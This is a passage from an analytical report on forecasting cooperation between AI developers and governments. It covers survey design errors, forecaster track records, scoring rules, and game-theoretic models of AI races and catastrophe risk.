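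The two questions can have very different answers. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* first considers an intermediate question, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

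Asking experts to predict what share of a panel will give a certain answer moves the forecast further from their own beliefs. Suppose LEAP asked in 2026 what percentage of panellists will say at the end of 2027 that the leading developers are cooperating. One panellist thinks there is a 10% chance of a binding limit. Nine out of ten panellists would surely call such a limit cooperation, but perhaps a fifth would say yes even without one, because they count the White House accord or a joint standards body. The expected share is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20, or 27%. A newspaper that reported "experts see a 27% chance of cooperation" would be giving a figure nearly three times this panellist's estimate of the chance of a binding limit.

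The panellist's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, it is the mean, 27%. Under absolute error, it is the median, 20%, because the share is 20% in nine cases out of ten. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted misreading the original question, and titotal thinks many others probably did too. If so, the 23% combines answers to different questions.

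The institute chose its wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count panellists' votes and score the forecasts. Its researchers also argued that the error had little effect on the main findings, which rest on several questions. titotal accepts both points and suggests asking forecasters first how likely a scenario is and then how the panel will vote, so that the first answer records their belief and the second can be scored. Forecasts about agreements between developers need no vote, since published documents can settle whether a binding limit exists.

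A commenter on titotal's post raised a separate problem with the three scenarios. Even the slow one had household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so panellists who expected less progress had no scenario to choose. Some may also have taken "slow" as a hint about what counts as a cautious forecast.

CFR's summary of its own survey contains a similar error. It reports that more than 70% of respondents called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. In fact, CFR had asked how far each of seven events would shift respondents' estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent, but CFR did not ask them to compare the chances of an accident, a treaty and a wave of protests. Respondents also named an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding global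 rules, but only on the assumption that such rules emerge. They could give that answer whether they put the chance of binding rules at 2% or 60%.

LEAP's 31% forecast for a harmful event by 2035 can't fill the gap either, because an event that kills 50 people might alarm governments less than the accident with "international repercussions" that CFR's respondents had in mind. A planner would still need the chance of an agreement after such an accident, which neither survey provides.

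### Public forecasts with few forecasters

Anyone can look up a question on a public forecasting site without paying for a panel. But these sites cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out. Questions about AI agreements also attract few people.

In Metaculus' conditional question *US-China AI Treaty?*, 11 forecasters gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did neither. The first condition was met and there was no treaty, so only the 1% forecast could be scored. It scored extremely well, but any other low forecast would have too. The forecasters may have seen a ban as a sign of worsening relations, though with only 11 of them, a couple of new answers could have closed the gap between the two forecasts.

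A question about a "treaty" also excludes less formal agreements. Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, interviewed Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the AI risk company Gladstone AI, who had interviewed arms-control negotiators. They think a treaty won't happen because the US Senate would have to ratify it. But they expect a deadly accident, after which President Trump would deal directly with President Xi to slow development. If they are right, a question about a treaty would resolve to no even though the two governments had agreed on a slowdown. The brothers also say that the United States lacks the technology to verify such a deal. Their argument is useful for writing forecasting questions, but it can't be scored as a forecast because they give no probability.

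Forecasters have also considered steps smaller than a treaty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), a joint project with Metaculus, covered confidence-building measures between the United States and China, which are steps that make accidental war less likely. Bill recounts in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* that the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that their presidents affirmed in November that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. These events are awkward cases for forecasters because they might build confidence but gave inspectors nothing to check.

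Forecasts like these also go out of date quickly. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. A planner shouldn't treat a 1% or 5% forecast made before that change as a current estimate.

A short deadline can also make a low probability misleading. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) showed a crowd forecast of 9% that the United States would introduce new export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights before the end of the year. Only two weeks remained, and a 9% chance every two weeks would amount to a 91% chance over a full year. Some of the 9% may also have come from people who had not updated their answers.

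Forecasters can break something as vague as rivalry into signs that can be measured. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried this with a crowd forecasting project called Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* compared the crowd's forecasts of several measures with projections from past data to find where the crowd expected trends to change. The early results pointed towards rising tension between the United States and China and more military spending on AI research. The method makes forecasts easy to score, but someone still has to decide which measures stand for rivalry and how much weight each deserves.

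### What forecasters have been asked about companies

The questions that do concern AI developers tend to be about size. On the same RAND site, the crowd gave an 81% chance that an American organisation would train a model with at least 10²⁷ computing operations before June 2027, and a 55% chance that a non-American one would. The chance that both would do so must lie between 36% and 55%, however the two events are related. Both doing so would be consistent with a race, but also with two companies that each want a better product and largely ignore each other.

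In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert expected the largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The experts may still have thought a limit on training was possible, since someone could give a binding limit a 30% chance and still expect rapid growth in the middle case.

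None of these questions covers whether developers would accept a shared limit or pause together, and forecasts about states can't replace forecasts about developers. Suppose a ministry wants to know the chance that leading American developers will be under a shared limit by 2030, through either a treaty or their own agreement. If the companies have a 10% chance of agreeing without a treaty, raising the chance of a treaty from 1% to 5% raises the total from about 11% to about 14.5%. If the chance of a treaty is 3%, raising the companies' own chance from 5% to 20% raises the total from about 8% to about 22%. The ministry's answer therefore depends mostly on the companies' chance of agreeing without a treaty, which nobody has asked forecasters to estimate.

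The Forecasting Research Institute accepts suggestions for future waves, so a ministry could, at little cost, propose that it put the question about a binding limit to several hundred experts. The question should ask for the probability of a limit by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030. The first of those answers could be scored in little more than a year. The question about restricted releases instead asked for a date for each level of probability, but an expert who thinks a limit has only a 20% chance of ever happening would have no year to enter for the 50% mark.

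## Whose forecasts about AI have proved accurate

Suppose several hundred people answer the question about a binding limit, and the superforecasters say 5% while the AI specialists say 15%. An average that weights the two groups equally is 10%. A ministry might hope to improve on this by finding out which group has been more accurate, but both groups' track records are mostly on other subjects.

### Superforecasters in world politics

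Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) describe how five university groups competed to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, to which some of these researchers belonged, relied on volunteers and won in all four years. Each year it called the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them into elite teams.

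Luck can't easily explain the superforecasters' results. People who do best in a contest partly by luck usually fall back towards the average in the next one, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row. They could predict which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

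Any panel can gain some of this advantage. Training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, and people who worked in teams beat those who worked alone. Mellers and colleagues attribute more than half of the gains from training, teamwork and selection to a reduction in random error. Organisers can also reduce random error by averaging more people's answers.

The tournaments had two advantages over a panel on AI developers: many questions and quick results. Their questions ran for only a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters after seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions each (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

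### Superforecasters against specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

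By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
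| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four results, though they too were surprised. An organiser could turn this into weights by dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios. Together, the results were about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. Updating equal weights by this ratio would give the experts more than 98% of the weight and raise the forecast for a binding limit from 10% to 14.8%.

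But the four results are not independent, because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. If the organiser counts that surprise only once, using the typical ratio of about 2.8, the experts get 74% of the weight and the forecast is 12.4%. A ministry that would act only if the forecast reached 20% would wait in either case.

Across all 38 questions, the experts' lead disappears, with superforecasters and experts working in their own fields almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

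The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. So the experts were closer when a technology advanced quickly and further off when it stalled. Optimism about their own fields could explain both results, even if they had no special skill at forecasting.

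Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. For a binding limit, the no-change rule gives a forecast of zero. A ministry needs forecasters who can tell when that rule is about to fail, and the tournament gives little reason to think that either group can.

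The organisers also could not use short-term accuracy to settle arguments about the long term. They had hoped to learn whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about catastrophes by 2100, but the correlations between accuracy and worry were all close to zero.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

More recently, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

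Some of the errors were very large. Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI systems reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their revenue had already reached $100 billion in July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

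Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then. Overall, though, events moved more slowly than the scenario predicted, at 70% to 90% of its pace.

Company leaders expected developments too early by a fairly regular amount. Todd found that what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months, so an organiser could multiply a leader's timetable for a new capability by up to three. The same correction wouldn't work for a leader's statements about cooperation, because the leader helps to decide what happens and has reasons to mislead rivals or regulators. For example, Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination four days before signing the White House accord, and applying a fixed correction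 to his statement would not have produced a good forecast of his signing.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, including some of his own, and all of them cover a period of rapid progress, so anyone who leaned towards fast progress would have looked good. Older forecasts did not err consistently in one direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked at a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. This even split shows a lack of bias, but the forecasts were not very accurate. A Rethink Priorities blog post gave the same survey a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis that found weak evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. Between 2021 and 2023 forecasters instead underestimated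 progress, at least on benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts did, which left the two groups' expectations close together. If an organiser gave superforecasters less weight because of their 2022 forecasts, they would be adjusting for an error that many superforecasters may have already corrected.

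Faster progress could make an agreement either more or less likely. Incidents caused by dangerous models, like those that led OpenAI to pause, strengthen the case for limits. But better models also bring in more money and military interest, which makes it harder to hold back. Someone who in 2022 correctly predicted the Olympiad result would still have had to work out which effect would be stronger. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment, so an accurate forecast of what AI can do is not enough to predict how society will respond.

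### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Forecasts about world politics are a closer parallel than forecasts about benchmarks. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a small number of forecasters how likely various states were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022 and published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

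| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 25-year questions on which a change occurred | 12% | 23% |
| Average Brier score of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score of others | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters, but specialists in border disputes did not. When the proliferation specialists gave a state more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not just raising the alarm about every country. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that on the 25-year questions they scored 0.97 at ranking states that went nuclear above states that didn't, and the others scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The follow-up also suggests that most of the questions may have been fairly easy.

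The evidence behind those figures is limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and 15 in total counted as proliferation experts. The 12% comes from five cases out of 42, but Tetlock asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so each counts twice. The specialists' success at spotting proliferation therefore rests on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of answers were zero. Someone who thought the probability was 2% had to choose between zero and 10%, so the study can't show who was good at telling small probabilities apart.

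Proliferation is a useful comparison because governments were deciding whether to acquire a dangerous technology while their rivals did the same. But specialists could use signs of weapons programmes, and they were predicting that states would pursue a technology, not that rivals would jointly accept a limit. An agreement between AI developers depends on at least two parties, as many border changes do, and specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. In Tetlock's earlier research on shorter-range forecasts, experts also struggled to beat simple base rates when predicting policy changes.

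### Few scored forecasts of how developers behave

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts of how developers or governments will act towards AI. The few available examples cover only parts of the problem.

*AI 2027* described a fictional leading company whose rivals were three to nine months behind in late 2025. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the real race was closer, with a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies. This graded forecast about rivalry covers only how close the competitors were, not what they chose to do. A narrow lead might frighten companies into racing harder, or it might make a shared limit easier to accept because no company would give up much of an advantage.

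The State of AI Report, a yearly review, grades its own predictions after 12 months. It marked one about chips as a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of export controls by 2022. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model was also marked as a miss, but later came true. The publishers defend the strict deadline because without it an early forecast could never be wrong. The same rule would count against a forecaster who thought companies were likely to sign a binding limit in 2027 if they signed one in January 2028. A ministry that needs inspectors ready in time might still prefer that forecaster to someone who had dismissed the idea.

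In the summer of 2026, entrants in a Metaculus tournament forecast whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The question concerned government conduct and had a clear deadline, but the tournament ranked entrants on all its questions together, so a high rank doesn't show skill at this kind of question. The 1% forecast for a treaty between the United States and China was also scored, but that score is no better evidence of skill.

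None of these forecasts was about whether two developers would accept a shared limit, so an organiser has no direct record for comparing superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders on that question.

### How many questions it would take

Building such a record would take a long time. Suppose two forecasters answer a series of questions about binding agreements, one always saying 2% and the other always saying 10%. If there is no agreement on the first question, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.01, so the 2% forecaster does better. But if the true chance is 10%, this happens 90% of the time, so the worse forecaster will probably be ahead after one question.

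If the true chance of an agreement is 10% on each of ten independent questions, there is still a 35% probability (0.9¹⁰) that no agreement occurs, and the forecaster who said 2% would then have the better score.

With 90 questions, the organisers should expect about two agreements if the 2% forecaster is right and about nine if the 10% forecaster is. They could trust the 10% forecaster if there are five or more agreements, and the 2% forecaster otherwise. They would then choose wrongly about 3% of the time if the true chance is 2%, and about 5% of the time if it is 10%. With noticeably fewer questions, no cut-off keeps both error rates at or below 5%.

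The Good Judgment Project could ask 90 questions in a season. At one question a year about a binding limit, reaching that number would take 90 years. Asking about each pair of developers separately would give ten questions a year for five companies, but the outcomes could be related, because one new law could bring several pairs into an agreement at once. If the outcomes for different pairs have an average correlation of 0.5, ten questions contain only about as much information as 1.8 independent ones (10 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5), and collecting the equivalent of 90 independent questions would take about 50 years instead of nine.

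Even a long series of questions may not distinguish forecasters who are close in skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. Scores varied so much from question to question that this lead was no evidence of greater skill.

A single rare event can also reverse a ranking of forecasters. In 1997, Tetlock's proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, while the others said 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better on the questions about the next 10 and 25 years, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

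Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and lower is better, as with the Brier score. Switching to it would make little difference when comparing the forecasters at 2% and 10%. What the 10% forecasters gained from one agreement would outweigh what the 2% forecasters gained from 15 questions without one on the Brier score, and from 18 on the logarithmic score. The choice of score matters more for people who dismiss an event almost entirely. If an agreement comes into force, forecasts of 2% and 0.1% get similar Brier scores (0.96 and 1.00) but very different logarithmic scores (3.9 and 6.9). Organisers who fear that a panel will be too dismissive should announce in advance that they will use the logarithmic score.

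Some signs of forecasting skill are visible before outcomes are known. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which the people whose forecasts were closest to the group's combined forecast tended to be among the most accurate. Choosing forecasters this way fails when the whole group is wrong in the same direction, as it was about AI progress in 2022, because it favours people who share the error.

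The facilitator can also check whether an expert's answers for different dates are consistent. Someone who sees a steady 5% chance of an agreement each year should give 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, for the four years to the end of 2030. Tetlock's forecasters mostly raised their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. The proliferation experts came closest to the correct figures, although expertise made no significant difference across both subjects. An expert who gives 5% for 2027 and only 6% for the whole period to 2030 may have a good reason, such as a bill that will either pass in 2027 or fail. The facilitator should ask for the reason before the second round.

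## Strategic models that take expert estimates as inputs

Nobody has a scored record of forecasting agreements between AI developers, so some researchers ask experts questions they may be better able to answer, such as how dangerous a race would be, how much the winner would gain, and how likely a developer that cheated would be to win. The researchers then use a game-theoretic model to work out whether each developer would benefit from keeping to a shared limit. Anyone who disagrees with an estimate can change it and recalculate. The game theorists who did poorly in Green's experiments apparently did not build models like this.

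### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two developers have agreed on a limit, and each can either keep to it or secretly break it and race. Each values the agreement at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. A developer that breaks the limit while its rival keeps to it has an 80% chance of winning. If both break it, each has a 50% chance. Any race may end in a catastrophe that ruins both. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

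| This developer | Its rival | Payoff if a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe | Payoff if the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limit | Keeps the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Races | Keeps the limit | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Races | Races | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Keeps the limit | Races | 0.27 | 0.21 |

With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 0.68. Each would have got 1 if both had kept the limit.

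With a 30% chance, a developer does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is keeping the limit or racing. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to chase a hare. It is stable for both developers to keep the limit or for both to race, so whether they cooperate depends on whether they trust each other.

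The game changes when 1.5 × 0.8 × (1 − the chance of catastrophe) equals 1, which happens when the chance is about 17%. Estimates of 15% and 20% therefore lead to different games, even though two experts who gave them would hardly disagree about the danger.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the second game a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence. A government might race because it thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But that same belief implies that a race could provoke a war between great powers, so a government that cares most about survival should prefer to cooperate.

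### When breaking an agreement would pay

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, use a model of this kind. The guarantees are devices attached to AI chips that could prove to outsiders how the chips have been used, or block forbidden uses. The players are two countries or blocs that have already agreed to limits. Neither gains by breaking them as long as:

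value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after breaking the agreement < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and that a race has at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74% (odds of about 3 to 1). They think chip-based verification could expose a violation quickly enough to make such good odds very unlikely.

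The 10% is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie doubled the 5% because the survey answers allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate, and probably left out smaller disasters such as a war. They chose 1.5 as a compromise for the value of winning. A country that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount might choose a value between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would choose a value near 1.

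The table shows the chance of winning above which breaking the agreement would be worthwhile, using other inputs in the same formula.

| Value of winning | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 89% | Never pays |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 44% | 56% |

If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the chance of winning needed to make breaking the agreement worthwhile falls from 74% to 56%. The chance of catastrophe would have to rise from 10% to about 33% to bring it back to 74%. If winning is worth 3 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a 37% chance of winning is enough. A country that breaks the agreement would have about a 50% chance of winning even if its rival noticed at once and responded, so no verification system could make this agreement stable. If winning is worth 10, even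 instant detection would make the agreement stable only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 80%.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much leaders want to win, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of this. A panel supplying inputs for this model would need to include diplomats and people who have worked with those leaders.

A country never gains by breaking the agreement, however likely it is to win, if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/(value of winning). If the value of winning is 1.5, the threshold is 33%. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/(value of winning), or 67%, which doesn't follow from their own inequality. They accept that "never" is unrealistic, because a country with a huge lead could give up some of it to make its systems safer.

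They also admit that most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, although the model values both outcomes at zero. Few experts would think to question that assumption, but it has a large effect on the result. If losing is worth 0.5 and their other inputs stay the same, the required chance of winning falls from 74% to 61%.

The same calculation shows whether a country in the lead would sign in the first place. With an 80% chance of winning, it would expect a payoff of 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) from racing and only 1 from the agreement. Its rival could make up the difference with concessions worth slightly more than 8% of the agreement's value.

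### Models of countries that might hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, consider two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that develops at normal speed while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than a half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c* from the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

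(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The game is a stag hunt if *c*, the expected cost of the added risk of catastrophe, is larger than the gain from accelerating alone. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* (the value of coming second) is 40 and *x* is 30%. A country then gains 0.2 × 60, or 12, by accelerating alone. If a catastrophe would cost 200, the game becomes a stag hunt when acceleration adds more than a 6% chance of one. If coming second is worth 70 instead of 40, the gain is only 6, and an added chance of more than 3% is enough. An expert who thinks the loser would still do well out of AGI therefore has more reason to be hopeful about cooperation.

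The countries can still end up racing, however great the harm. In this model, two accelerating countries create no more danger than one, so once one accelerates, the other improves its own chances by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two created more danger than one.

Another version of the model has many rounds, in which countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose a country that accelerates alone gains 10 after subtracting the harm from the added danger. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, countries that have committed to one speed keep to the normal speed only if it earns them at least 10 × 0.1/0.9, or 1.1, more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 10. Countries that expect AGI soon are therefore harder to hold to an agreement, so experts'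 forecasts of when it will arrive are another input to the model.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a third model, and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their formulas give how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before a country prefers to pause. The table applies the formulas to two equally advanced countries.

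| Inputs | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, winner takes all, outcome depends strongly on capability | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both countries race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each country pauses regardless of what the other does.

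In the model, doubling the risk of racing from 15% to 30% makes a joint pause easier to sustain but makes it much harder to get a country to pause alone. A racing country gains speed by skipping safety work, so setting its risk higher also makes it faster. But an expert might put the risk at 30% because advanced AI is hard to control, not because racers would cut more corners. The model can't represent that belief, so entering the expert's estimate would give a misleading answer.

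When one country is far ahead, it and its rival may want different things. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both race or both pause, it prefers to pause whether or not its rival does. But the rival keeps racing unless a catastrophe is almost four times as bad as winning is good, because racing is its only real chance to overtake the leader.

Roussel and colleagues arrived at 15% by weighing several surveys, including the one behind Aarne and Petrie's 10%, so the two models don't provide independent evidence about the danger. Roussel and colleagues also argue that polls, open letters and new government institutes show growing concern about losing control of AI, which could make a moratorium more plausible. But a poll that finds voters consider AI a risk doesn't measure how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing to China, and the outcome of the game depends on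 that comparison.

### What drives companies to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A faster company is more likely to win the commercial lead, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same share for every company, chosen to maximise their combined profits.

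The race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. If the companies still choose separately but speed no longer helps them win the lead, the chance is about 12%. Removing the contest for leadership therefore achieves about 91% of the common rule's reduction in risk (63 of 69 percentage points).

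The remaining difference arises because each company counts only the danger to itself, which is about a third of the total danger it creates. If Gan first makes the companies count all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

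These results are sensitive to the estimated danger:

| | 75% chance of catastrophe in the race | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share averaged over both orders | 65% | 44% |

A ministry that accepted the figures in the first column might concentrate on reducing competition between companies. If it accepted those in the second, it would have more reason to make companies pay for the danger they impose on others. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points in the first case, compared with 21 in the second.

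The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for regulation that gave the figure "for the sake of example". Gan presents it as the upper end of a range, not as an estimate. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, the model cannot explain why companies would put half their computing power into research, however weak or strong the contest for leadership is. AI researchers' median estimates are lower than that, at 5% to 10%, but they were not estimates for a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous.

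The contest's importance also comes partly from how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then calculated how strongly the contest must reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore can't show that real companies race for this reason. If the prize for leadership were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and the contest rewarded speed just as strongly, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 49%. Experts on the AI market could help estimate that share.

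### The same danger can have opposite effects

In Aarne and Petrie's model, an agreement is self-enforcing if the chance of catastrophe is high enough. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge fails even when that chance is 75%, because each company would gain by speeding up again. The results differ partly because breaking the agreement in Aarne and Petrie's model starts a full race, with all its danger, while a company in Gan's model can speed up slightly without its rivals responding.

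*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back to let safety research catch up, and at high levels the race is no longer stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that greater danger makes racing rational in more situations. It assumes that whoever comes second has no control over the outcome, so even a small chance of control is better than none. In that model, heavy enough legal liability for the developer can stop the race.

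Even if all the experts agreed on the chance of catastrophe, an organiser might still not know whether that risk makes cooperation more or less likely. It would help to ask the experts which assumptions fit the developers, such as whether a company that falls behind could catch up, and whether rivals would notice and respond if one developer sped up slightly. Running several models with the same estimates would show which conclusions depend on the choice of model.

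### Why a rational agreement may not happen

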